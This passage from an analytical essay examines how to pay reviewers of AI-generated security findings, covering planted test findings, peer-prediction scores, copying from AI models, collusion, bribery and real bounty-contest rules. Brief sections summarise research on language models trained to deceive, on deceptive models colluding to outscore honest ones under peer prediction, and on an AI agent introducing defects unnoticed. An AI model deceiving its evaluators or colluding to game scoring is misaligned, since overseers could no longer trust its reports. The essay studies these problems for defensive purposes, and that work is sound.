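*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes another approach, asking reviewers what someone less careful would say. It assumes that only reviewers who do the work know both what the work shows and what a quick look suggests. For example, a careful reviewer could reject a finding and predict that anyone who read only the summary would accept it. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes rating each peer-prediction scheme by the amount of spot-checking that would work equally well, because earlier ways of comparing peer prediction with spot-checking had given contradictory results.

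Wright and co-authors used the flat-sum scheme for peer grading in a large class over three years and reported that it worked well. De Alfaro and co-authors arrange reviewers in layers so that fewer trusted verdicts are needed. Trusted graders check the top layer, whose grades then serve as the standard for the next one. This might help an organiser with only a few security experts, but reviewers must know which layer they are in.

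### How much to pay for each check

Spot checks on ordinary findings have the same base rate as the batch. The organiser can choose the base rate for planted findings, so they are a much better basis for pay when nearly all findings in the batch are valid.

Suppose 10% of the findings in a queue are planted, half of them valid and half invalid, and the organiser pays a bonus only for correct answers to those. A careful reviewer judges 90% of the planted findings correctly, and a reviewer who doesn't look judges 50% correctly. Looking raises the chance of a bonus on each finding by 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so a bonus of $2,500 covers the $100 cost of looking.

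If the organiser instead checks 10% of ordinary findings in the 94% batch and pays by the quadratic rule, the payment unit must be about $62,000, ten times the roughly $6,200 needed when the organiser checks everything.

| Which 10% the organiser scores | Payment rule | Largest payment | Average pay of a careful reviewer, per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted findings, half valid | Fixed bonus | $2,500 | $225 |
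| Planted findings, half valid | Quadratic | $6,250 | $569 |
| Ordinary findings, 94% valid | Base-rate bet | $20,833 | $225 |
| Ordinary findings, 94% valid | Quadratic | $61,940 | $5,944 |

The roughly 25-fold difference has two causes. Using the quadratic rule instead of a fixed bonus multiplies the payment by 2.5, and scoring a lopsided sample instead of an even one multiplies it by about 10. The base-rate bet brings the average payment back down to $225, but it requires offering a rare prize of more than $20,000.

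Planted findings also solve the problem that made the fixed bonus useless in the 94% batch. Since only planted findings count towards the bonus, a reviewer with the signal "invalid" should answer as if the finding were planted. Nine in ten planted findings with that signal are invalid, so writing "invalid" is nine times as likely to earn the bonus as writing "valid". The organiser therefore gets the reviewer's signal and can apply the base rate itself.

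Pay also depends less on chance than when the organiser follows up one rejection in ten. A careful reviewer of 100 findings would see ten planted ones and have a 99% chance of getting at least seven right.

The required bonus is $250 divided by the planted share, or $5,000 at 5% and $12,500 at 2%. To avoid paying guessers $125 per finding, an organiser can pay $1,250 for a correct answer on a planted finding and charge $1,250 for a wrong one. On average, guessing then earns nothing and careful work earns exactly the $100 it costs.

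Reviewing 100 planted findings costs $10,000 in reviewers' time and reveals nothing new about anyone's software, whereas a spot check confirms or corrects a verdict on a real finding. The same planted finding can go to several reviewers, but only until they start to recognise it.

### Making planted findings

Yin and colleagues call planted items *sentinels* and suggest two ways to make them. The organiser can insert an error into an AI system's answer, or reuse an old wrong answer that people have since corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in quantity. Old mistakes are scarcer, but harder to recognise as planted because the AI system really made them.

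An organiser could create invalid planted findings by editing reports of confirmed vulnerabilities to name a version that already contains the fix, or a route to the flawed code that an earlier check blocks. It could also reuse false positives that maintainers have rejected with a clear explanation. For valid planted findings, it could use the AI system's original reports of confirmed vulnerabilities, ideally with a reproduction that fails after the patch is applied.

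The queue needs both valid and invalid planted findings. If all of them were invalid, a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting everything unread, while a careful reviewer would collect 90%. Accepting everything would work the same way if all of them were valid. Even a 70–30 split would double the required bonus to $5,000, because a reviewer who always guessed the more common answer would be right 70% of the time.

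Yin and colleagues' sentinels are all errors. This works in their model because a reviewer who doesn't look can only accept the AI system's answer. With a yes-or-no verdict, a lazy reviewer could instead reverse every answer. To plant only invalid findings, an organiser would have to require reviewers to identify the mistake, and somebody would have to judge those explanations.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied planted items for people who choose between two answers from a language model. Under their theory, a planted question should have a nearly certain correct answer and look like the other questions. Certainty can be hard to achieve with security findings. If the organiser planted one of curl's "just bugs", a careful reviewer could fail it by using a different definition of "valid". Severity ratings on which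 experts disagree would be even worse. The answer also should not be obvious, because reviewers who check the planted finding should do better than those who don't.

### How reviewers might recognise them

Planted findings give reviewers a reason to examine the whole queue only if reviewers can't recognise them before doing the work. Published vulnerabilities are the easiest to recognise, because a reviewer can search the CVE catalogue or the project's list of fixes, and an AI assistant may already know them. A conscientious reviewer would also find them while checking for duplicates. Unpublished vulnerabilities are harder to recognise, but sharing them with more people before a patch exists increases the risk of a leak.

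Other clues include an old version number, an altered sentence that doesn't match the rest of the report, or a mistake much cruder than the AI system usually makes. Reviewers who talk to each other may notice the same finding in several queues.

Reviewers who can recognise some of the planted findings still have an incentive to examine the rest, but the bonus has to be larger. Yin and colleagues show that the bonus needed depends on how likely a reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary-looking finding is planted. If that belief is 8% instead of 10%, the bonus in the running example has to rise from $2,500 to $3,125. If reviewers recognise 5 of the 10 planted findings in every 100 on sight, only 5 of the other 95 are planted, and the bonus has to be $4,750. The organiser also pays bonuses on the planted findings that reviewers recognised. If reviewers can recognise all the planted findings,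 no bonus will make them examine the others.

It does much less harm if a reviewer recognises a planted finding only after checking it. In a queue of 1,000 from the 94% batch, 50 of the 104 invalid findings would be planted, so a reviewer who found a false positive would have good reason to suspect a test. But the reviewer would already have done the checking, and would still earn most by reporting the result honestly.

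### What planted items do for attention

Planted questions can expose careless work. Liu, Cai and colleagues ran experiments with paid annotators on Prolific and found that their planted "golden questions" revealed annotators' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which answer to choose. This supports making planted items look like real work. However, the annotators only had to say which of two texts they preferred, which takes far less effort than checking a vulnerability.

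The same researchers analyse a common contract that pays a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test on the golden questions. They find that extra questions improve this contract much more slowly than they improve an ordinary statistical test, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. In the running example, a reviewer judges 100 findings, ten of them planted, and earns a bonus for getting at least seven of the ten right. With a bonus of about $12,270, reading every finding and tossing a coin for every finding both earn the reviewer about $2,100 on average after costs. But reading 70 findings and tossing a coin for the other 30 earns about $3,300. Paying for each correct answer on a planted finding avoids this, because every finding the reviewer reads then adds the same amount to expected pay.

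Airports have long used planted items to test baggage screeners. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns after responding whether it was a test. Real weapons are so rare that managers could not otherwise measure how often a screener misses one. Rarity may also affect attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and argues that checking AI output could therefore become more expensive as the output improves.

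With 10% planted findings, the share of invalid findings in the 94% batch would rise from 6% to 10.4%, which might help reviewers stay alert. But a screener searches an image for seconds, while a reviewer may read code for hours, so the benefit could be much smaller for reviewers. Threat image projection is also better evidence that an organisation can use planted items routinely than that basing pay on them improves people's work.

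Effort and attention may not be enough to catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Higher pay might have made participants run more checks, but not necessarily ones that could expose the defects.

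In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. Reviewers with those rates would correctly judge 67% of planted findings if half were valid, and the bonus would have to be about $5,900 instead of $2,500. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest, so an organiser who plants crude mistakes will overestimate how many naturally occurring ones its reviewers catch.

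It is also unclear whether effort rises gradually with pay, as Yin and colleagues assume. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up nine lines of a company's accounts to check a draft, and in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but if people behaved similarly, a bonus just below the necessary level would achieve nothing. Yin and colleagues' simulations with survey and protein data don't settle the question, because the simulated reviewers followed the model's assumptions about effort. Their full method reduced the budget for a given statistical precision by 70–80% in these simulations, but part of the method was a better choice of which items to label.

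### Combining planted items with peer prediction

Planted findings are easy to score when reviewers trust the organiser to hold the answers. A blockchain may have no such organiser, so Zhao and colleagues plant items but set pay by comparing verifiers' reports with each other.

They call the planted items *flags*. A verifier reports whether an item is honest, is dishonest or contains a particular type of flag. Since flags appear at a known rate, careful verifiers' reports vary even when nobody cheats, so the impossibility theorem's premise no longer holds. A verifier who writes "honest" every time will disagree with careful ones about the flagged items.

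The designer then calculates a payment for every pair of reports. If the other verifiers are honest, a verifier must expect to profit from checking and reporting honestly, and to lose money with any other fixed strategy. The safety margin, *δ*, is the distance of this expected profit or loss from zero. Finding suitable payments is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. With more than two verifiers, each receives the average payment from being compared with all the others.

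In the researchers' example, half the items contain one of two types of flag, and each verifier has a 50% chance of noticing a given flag because they inspect only half the items. The payments range from −7.2 to 7.4 times the cost of inspecting one item. In the same unit, honest verifiers expect to make at least 0.2 after costs, and all others expect to lose at least 0.2. These incentives hold as long as fewer than 4.5% of items are dishonest.

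The margin also protects against malicious verifiers, who may lose money on purpose to disrupt the system. If every payment is between −*N* and *N* and there are *n* verifiers, one malicious verifier can change another's expected pay by at most 2*N* / (*n* − 1). The margin can therefore absorb up to *δ*(*n* − 1) / 2*N* malicious verifiers. With *δ* = 0.2 and *N* = 7.4, that is 1.35% of the other verifiers, so the group needs at least 75 members for the guarantee to cover one malicious verifier. This is a worst-case bound, and the scheme might tolerate more. Larger payments relative to the cost of checking would raise the tolerated share, but only up to a limit that depends on how well verifiers' observations predict each other.

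The example would need changes before an organiser could use it for security findings. It assumes that a verifier never mistakes honest work for dishonest, but a careful reviewer in the running example rejects a tenth of valid findings. In the batch where 94% of findings are valid, the 6% that are invalid also exceed the 4.5% limit, although a designer who knew that figure could include it in the calculation. With three or four reviewers per finding, the guarantee would not cover even one malicious reviewer. An organiser whom reviewers trust would do better to score planted findings against the known answers, so that each reviewer's pay for them doesn't depend on what anyone else reports.

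Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantee to small groups of colluding verifiers, but only if the members don't share what they have seen. If they do, one member can check an item and the rest can copy the result without checking it themselves. Members who have checked an item and disagree can also often raise their combined pay by all sending the same report.

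## Shared AI tools and collusion among reviewers

Reviewers can give the same wrong verdict without talking to each other. Two who ask the same AI model about a finding may get the same answer, and two who read the same persuasive write-up may make the same mistake. Other reviewers conspire, by agreeing in advance what to say or taking money to say it. The verdicts can look identical in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Keeping reviewers apart makes it harder to conspire, but it doesn't stop them from consulting the same model.

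### What two copies of one answer earn

Suppose a model judges 80% of findings correctly, whether they are valid or invalid. Two reviewers paste in its answer without reading anything. In the 50% batch, the difference score (agreement on shared findings minus agreement on unrelated ones) treats them better than careful reviewers:

| 50% batch | Two careful reviewers | Two reviewers who paste one model's answer |
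|---|---|---|
| Both say "valid" | 41% | 50% |
| Both say "invalid" | 41% | 50% |
| They disagree | 18% | 0% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 20% |
| Average difference score | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Pay per finding at $312.50 a point | $100 | $156 |

Reviewers who paste the shared AI tool's answers get the highest possible average score, 0.50, even though they judge one finding in five incorrectly. They also save the $100 that a review costs.

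The gap is wider in the 94% batch, where the pasters average 0.36 and careful reviewers 0.072. With a better model, one that is right 90% of the time, the pasters would average only 0.25, because it would mark findings "invalid" less often and its answers would vary less. The score measures how much two sets of verdicts have in common, whether or not the shared part is true.

Pasting can pay even if nobody else does it. In the 50% batch, a reviewer who pastes while their peer works carefully makes $75 profit per finding, the same as the earlier reviewer who judged findings by bug type, while careful work only breaks even.

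Planted findings have a similar weakness. The $2,500 bonus in the previous section was enough to make reviewing better than guessing, but a reviewer who pastes a model's answers gets 80% of the planted findings right and earns $200 per finding in the queue. A careful reviewer earns $225, but the work costs $100, which leaves $125. The bonus would have to be $10,000 to make up the difference. A cheaper solution is to test possible planted findings on popular models first, and choose a set that the models get right only half the time. Pasting is then no better than guessing, and $2,500 is enough again, provided that careful reviewers still get 90% right. They may not, because findings that models get wrong may also be harder for people.

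Even if the model is good, a reviewer who pastes its verdict adds nothing that the organiser couldn't have learned by querying the model directly for far less than $100.

### How often paid people use AI

No study seems to have measured AI use among security reviewers, but paid survey respondents use AI a great deal on some platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded their copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All the respondents had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so a good record did not rule out AI use.

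Countermeasures against AI use had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific respondents asked to avoid AI showed signs of using it, but only four of 50 showed such signs without the request. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced suspected AI use to an estimated 27.5% at least, but 29.4% of respondents then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Earlier estimates fall between these extremes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them to answer open questions.

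Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and a security reviewer has more skill and more at stake than someone earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey. But their method relied heavily on pasted text, and a reviewer who asks a model and then clicks "invalid" leaves much less to detect.

People can also be swayed by a model's answer when they aren't trying to save effort. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, majority labels from groups of five annotators overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions 40% of the time when the annotators worked unaided, and 81–87% when they could see the suggestions. They worked no faster with the suggestions, but felt more confident. Their task was to identify themes in conversations, which often has no single right answer, so the effect may be weaker when a reviewer can run a reproducer. But every reviewer of an AI-generated finding starts by reading an AI system's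 opinion, because the finding itself is one.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking reviewers to use different models would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

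Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Smaller open models made different mistakes, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges.

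Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Combining the votes with Dawid and Skene's method or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and an independent one.

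In the running example, suppose two reviewers paste answers from different models. Each model is right 80% of the time, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.56. The reviewers agree on 86% of findings in the 50% batch and earn an average of 0.36, still more than two careful reviewers earn.

The evidence on whether models make the same mistakes about code is mixed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which models voted on generated code and repairs, and converged on the same plausible but wrong answers. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), models often disagreed about the same piece of code, and some caught vulnerabilities that others missed. Neither result comes from testing models on the reviewer's task, which is to judge someone else's written claim about a vulnerability.

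A model that judges another model's work may approve errors it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company. A reviewer takes the same risk when checking a finding with a model from the company whose system produced it.

### Paying only for what the model missed

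When the type of bug revealed the answer, the remedy was to compare findings of the same type. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an AI model's answers. The organiser asks a model for a verdict on each finding and groups the findings by verdict. It then calculates the difference score as usual, but draws each comparison finding from the shared finding's group.

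A reviewer who pastes in the model's answer gives the same verdict on every finding in a group, so their points cancel out. Careful reviewers still earn some points because they notice differences between findings that the model grouped together.

| Average score | Ordinary difference score | Conditioned on the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% batch, two careful reviewers | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| 50% batch, two pasters | 0.50 | 0 |
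| 94% batch, two careful reviewers | 0.072 | 0.064 |
| 94% batch, two pasters | 0.36 | 0 |

A point must be worth $1,561 to cover the cost of a $100 review in the 94% batch. This is only 13% more than under the ordinary score, because an 80% accurate model adds little to what the organiser already knows from the base rate.

The zeros depend on the organiser and the reviewers getting identical answers from the model. If both reviewers paste from a different model, whose errors correlate at 0.56 with those of the organiser's model, they average 0.24 in the 50% batch. Careful reviewers average 0.205, so cheating again scores higher. When the organiser doesn't know which model reviewers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score for several models and using the lowest. This would reduce the pasters' score to zero if their model were among them.

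The same model can give different answers to the same question. In one study, five models, including GPT-4, each produced three sets of labels for existing datasets about offensive comments and about preferences between chatbot answers. Conditioning on one set reduced the correlation between the other two but didn't remove it. The remaining correlation was weaker than the correlation between human labellers, as long as the organiser's labels came from the right model.

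This is enough to guarantee that honest work earns more than what the paper calls *naive strategies*, in which a reviewer works honestly on some findings and pastes or guesses on the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover a reviewer who does the work and then mixes the result with the model's answer, for example by saying "invalid" if either of them found a problem. It can't be extended to that case because the organiser's copy of the model doesn't explain all the correlation between the reviewers' copies.

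The researchers also tested whether the score could expose cheats. They replaced some labellers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the chatbot preferences, a randomly chosen real labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time under the new score, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement and 68% under Dawid and Skene's method. On the three sets of labels for offensive comments, the improvement over correlated agreement was only one or two percentage points. When there were few copiers, or they used a variety of models, the older methods worked well too.

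Nobody in these tests changed their behaviour in response to a payment. The method also assumes that people are better judges than the model. If a model became much better than the reviewers, whatever their answers still had in common after conditioning on the model's answer might be mostly shared mistakes, and the organiser would be paying for those. Nor does the method remove errors that people share but the model doesn't make. If a confident write-up fools both reviewers but not the model, they still earn points for making the same mistake.

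### When the reviewers are AI models

An organiser could also use AI models as reviewers and score them by peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, did this for models that answer questions. A third model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer twice, before and after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is

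log Pr(first model's answer | second model's answer) − log Pr(first model's answer),

so it earns more if its answer helps the expert to predict the first.

To test this, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which cut its accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2% in the most heavily trained version. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and accuracy recovered to 43.2%. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. Peer prediction was better at identifying deceptive models when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. The researchers think a weak expert relies more on the answers it sees, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more and loses more points.

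Their theorems don't cover collusion, and one of their tests shows why that matters. When one of four models was deceptive, it scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a smaller expert, the honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were unclear only when three were.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used DMI, the determinant-based payment, in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model answers questions, and three others judge the answers and adjust their judgments to raise their DMI scores. The judges' majority vote reached 87.0% on a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative, and 70.7% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0%. On a much harder set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 18.1% to 22.5%.

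These results suggest that peer prediction can improve AI reviewers without known answers, at least while most of them are honest. They are much weaker evidence about paid human reviewers. Chen and colleagues assume that judging takes no effort, which removes the $100 problem. Their judges also start close to honest behaviour and training keeps them there, whereas people can choose any strategy and discuss it with each other. The paper also assumes that the models' errors are conditionally independent because each model works separately, but Kim and colleagues found correlated errors, which makes this assumption doubtful even for models.

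### Five kinds of collusion

Theories of peer prediction often don't account for collusion. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, assume that people may lie but don't collude, and that each takes part only once. Security reviewers may work through a queue for months, which gives them time to find each other and collude.

| Type of collusion | Payments that fail | What helps |
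|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same answer | Simple matching, peer prediction with one peer | Comparing verdicts across findings |
| Secret code based on the finding | Difference score, correlated agreement, DMI | Random pairing in a large pool, trusted peers |
| One person with many accounts | All peer comparisons, and pay for accuracy buys the same review twice | Identity checks, random pairing |
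| Bribery | Peer comparisons, if the briber reaches both reviewers | Hidden assignments, trusted checks |
| Deals between reviewers and submitters | The same as for bribery | Random assignment after submission, trusted checks |

Random assignment and hidden peers don't stop reviewers from all answering "valid" on every finding, because they can settle on that answer without communicating. Payments that compare verdicts across findings remove any gain from doing this.

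Colluding reviewers can get round those payments with a *secret code*. In the 94% batch, they could reject every finding whose identifier ends in certain digits, chosen so that they reject about 15% of findings. Their share of rejections would look normal, and they would average 0.255 points, or $353 per finding at $1,385 a point. Hiding the identifiers wouldn't prevent this, because reviewers have to see the finding itself and can base a code on anything in it, such as the length of a function's name.

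Random pairing works better because a colluder who meets a careful reviewer earns nothing on average, since the ring's code is unrelated to whether the finding is valid. If points are worth twice the minimum, joining the ring becomes profitable when about 11% of a reviewer's possible peers belong to it. Higher pay raises this threshold, but never above 22%. Ten colluders in a pool of 200 would meet each other less than 5% of the time, so they would earn more by working honestly. A small pool offers much less protection. Anthropic uses six outside firms, and although nothing suggests that any of them collude, if two of them shared a code, they would meet in a fifth of their pairings.

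*One person with many accounts* doesn't need a code, because they can review a finding carefully once and submit the verdict twice. If the organiser pairs the two accounts in the 94% batch, each earns $349 per finding, or $699 in all for one $100 review. The organiser can't detect this with planted findings, because both verdicts are as accurate as the organiser hoped, and so pays twice for one opinion and treats it as two.

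In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk respondents in the basic version had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin see this as a possible sign of coordination. Contracts and verified bank accounts make it harder to create false identities than on an open platform, but a verified reviewer could still lend their account to someone else.

*Bribery* is cheaper when pay depends on agreement. A reviewer in the 94% batch who gets the signal "invalid" but says "valid" loses about $676 on average if the peer is honest. If both reviewers are bribed, their answers match, and each loses only about $133 compared with both being honest. A reviewer who believes the other has taken a bribe does better by saying "valid" even without being bribed.

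The briber might not have to pay anything. Suppose it promises $2,400 to any reviewer who says "valid" while the other says "invalid". Each reviewer then does better by saying "valid", whatever the other says. So both say it, and the briber owes nothing. Cryptocurrency developers call this a "P + epsilon" attack.

If the organiser instead knows the truth and uses the base-rate bet, the lie still costs each reviewer $676, even if the other is bribed too. Curl's old bounty averaged about $1,100 per vulnerability, so a submitter could afford two bribes of $133 out of it, but not two of $676. A large enough bounty would cover both, so the organiser should also conceal who is reviewing each finding.

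In *reviewer–submitter deals*, the submitter bribes the reviewer with part of the bounty, and sometimes the two may be the same person. The organiser can make these deals less likely to succeed by choosing reviewers at random after the finding arrives. If 10 of 100 reviewers have a deal with the submitter and the organiser draws two, both will be among the ten only 0.9% of the time. Removing the submitter's name is less reliable, because the submitter can put an agreed phrase in the report. The organiser could have a language model reword reports before reviewers see them, but this might lose a technical detail.

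A colluding reviewer might also reject a valid finding so that a partner can report it elsewhere or use it in an attack. Maintainers who follow up on accepted findings will never see the rejected one, so only random re-examination of rejected findings is likely to catch this kind of collusion.

### Payments designed to resist coalitions

In work published in 2007 and 2009, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings tried to design payments that resist collusion. They used optimisation to search for the lowest payments that make honesty an equilibrium and leave a given coalition no better strategy than honesty. The result depends on whether the coalition includes everyone, whether its members can play different roles, and whether they can pay each other.

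Each reviewer's payment depends on a comparison with several peers instead of one. In a simple version for the 50% batch, four reviewers judge each finding, and if exactly three agree, each of those three wins a prize. If the others are careful and honest, a careful reviewer wins 22% of the time and one who doesn't look at the finding wins 13.5% of the time. A prize of $1,157 therefore covers the cost of looking. If all four say "valid", or all follow the same code, nobody is paid.

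Four reviewers who can talk to each other could arrange a three-to-one split on every finding and take turns being the odd one out. Each would then win 75% of the time and average $868 per finding for no work, compared with $256 before costs for honest reviewers. The organiser can add conditions that rule out such arrangements, but they make the payments harder to understand. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with sweets, most players under one four-player rule already answered almost at random.

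No payment rule based only on verdicts can deter collusion by a group that includes every reviewer and shares its earnings. Some combination of verdicts must produce the highest total payment, and the group can submit that combination every time without reading anything. Honest reviews can't earn the group more on average, and they cost $100 each.

The organiser can solve this by paying the other reviewers only for comparisons with trusted reviewers. Answering by whether the identifier is odd or even then earns nothing, and even if the trusted reviewers judge only 10% of the findings, a point worth $3,125 is enough to pay for careful work. The other reviewers must not be able to tell which findings those are. Mixing trusted reviewers in as ordinary peers is much more expensive. In the 50% batch, if everyone else answers by the identifier, trusted reviewers have to make up more than 61% of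 the peers before honesty pays better.

### Courts and oracles that pay for agreement

Some blockchain services already pay people for agreeing with each other when large sums are at stake. An *oracle* tells programs on a blockchain what has happened outside it. In the UMA oracle, someone proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody disputes it. Holders of UMA's token settle disputes by secret vote, weighted by the tokens they hold. Those who vote with the majority earn rewards, and those who don't lose part of their stake.

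Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle disputed bets. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading let users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Ukraine and the United States had not signed one, but UMA's voters settled the market as "yes". Users accused a large token holder of casting about 5 million votes, roughly a quarter of the total, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the question and called the situation unprecedented. It refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure, and said it would work with UMA to improve monitoring.

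The size of the vote doesn't show whether the holder was manipulating the result or read the question differently. Either way, the protection is weak, because someone with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the rest to win, and voters who lose money for being in the minority have a reason to join the side they expect to win. A voter may also have bet on the outcome, much like a reviewer with a share in the bounty.

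Kleros, an online court for disputes on the blockchain, also pays jurors for agreeing with the majority, but it draws them at random from people who have deposited its tokens, so a briber can't know in advance whom to approach. But people who deposit more tokens are more likely to be drawn, so someone rich enough can buy seats. The losing side can appeal to a larger jury, which makes buying a majority more expensive. An organiser of security reviews can give each verified person one vote regardless of wealth, and can send a disputed finding to the software's maintainer, whose answer doesn't depend on guessing what the reviewers will say.

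## How security programmes pay for checking in practice

Most people who check security findings earn the same whatever verdict they give. Companies mainly give incentives to submitters, who earn a bounty if a reviewer accepts their report and increasingly face penalties if the reviewer rejects it. The main exceptions are some contests for auditing blockchain software, which have paid reviewers based on how their verdicts compare with other people's.

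### Who checks findings and what they earn

Salaried staff check reports at many large companies. At Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, a senior security engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. A salary doesn't directly reward a correct verdict, but an employer can track an engineer's work for years and notice when a flaw they rejected resurfaces. Companies rarely publish how much accuracy counts towards bonuses or promotion.

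Other programmes hire outside firms to check findings. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd sort reports for their clients, and six firms review findings for Anthropic. The reviewers' payment terms don't seem to be public, but they matter a lot. Reviewers have a reason to rush if they are paid per finding and to work slowly if they are paid by the hour, and neither fee depends on whether the verdict is right. Volunteer maintainers usually earn nothing for checking, but they have a reason to get it right because the software is theirs.

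The most detailed public terms come from audit contests for *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. A project offers a prize pool, and researchers have a limited time to search its contracts for flaws. Judges then decide which reports are valid, which are duplicates and how severe each flaw is.

Code4rena appointed one impartial judge to each contest and paid them part of the pool as a "guaranteed payout". It also paid validators, who closed invalid reports and grouped duplicates before the judge began. Under Code4rena's *Awarding process*, the project team and the researchers had 48 hours to review the judge's decisions. Zellic, the security company that owned Code4rena, called judging "tedious (and thankless)" work that often involved hundreds or thousands of reports. A judge who skimmed them would have earned the same from that contest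 as a careful one. Judges' incentive to be careful came from the chance that researchers would object and from wanting more work from Code4rena.

CodeHawks, another contest platform, makes its community judges compete for a share of the prize pool. According to its *Payouts and Rewards*, the five judges with the most points split 7.5% of the pool equally, up to a total of $15,000. In a $50,000 contest, each of the five gets $750 and the sixth gets nothing, so extra care raises pay only for judges near fifth place. The amount set aside for judges stops growing once the prize pool reaches $200,000, even if a larger contest attracts more reports.

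### Sherlock's pay for agreement

Sherlock's contests came closest to the schemes that pay reviewers for agreeing. Sherlock's *Community Judging* describes a system in which hundreds of judges could vote on the same reports for a share of about 8% of the prize pool. Each vote had a weight, called *signal*, of between 10 and 1,000:

1. Judges rated a report high, medium or invalid and said whether it was a duplicate. Everyone could see the votes and comments as they came in.
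2. The reward for judging a report rose over time, but the reward for choosing a particular answer fell as others chose it.
3. Sherlock settled a report once enough signal supported one answer. A report that divided the judges needed more.
4. Judges gained points and signal for correct verdicts and lost them for incorrect ones, and they split the money in proportion to their points.

In Sherlock's example, Alice earns 25 points for a correct verdict on one report and loses 10 for an incorrect verdict on another. Bob earns 5 for giving the same correct verdict as Alice. Alice ends with 15 points and Bob with 5, so Alice receives three-quarters of the money.

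According to Sherlock's *Judging*, a lead judge then reviewed the controversial reports. In effect, judges earned money for agreeing with each other on most reports and with the expert lead judge on the controversial ones.

Letting judges see each other's votes undermines this kind of payment, because they can copy a respected colleague instead of reading the code. Sherlock's falling rewards discouraged copying, but even a small reward is attractive when earning it takes no work. The falling rewards also encouraged judges to answer quickly.

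Sending the expert only the reports that reviewers disagree on saves time but misses mistakes that all the reviewers make. Careful reviewers who work independently rarely make the same mistake, so few errors remain after an expert settles their disagreements. But reviewers who paste answers from the same AI model never disagree, so the expert sees none of the reports they review.

Judges were also paid little per report. In a $50,000 contest, they shared about $4,000. If the contest drew 500 reports, the number Sherlock uses to illustrate its schedule, that would be $8 per report, split among everyone who judged it correctly. Duplicates and obvious mistakes take little time to judge, but $8 is far less than the $100 a careful review would cost. Sherlock says its judges often got 90% of reports right within a day. If it measured this against the final results, the figure is partly circular,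 because the judges' own votes helped decide those results.

| Who checks | What their pay depends on | Reward for careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried engineers | Employment | Indirect, through the employer's opinion |
| Contracted firms | Terms not public | Unknown |
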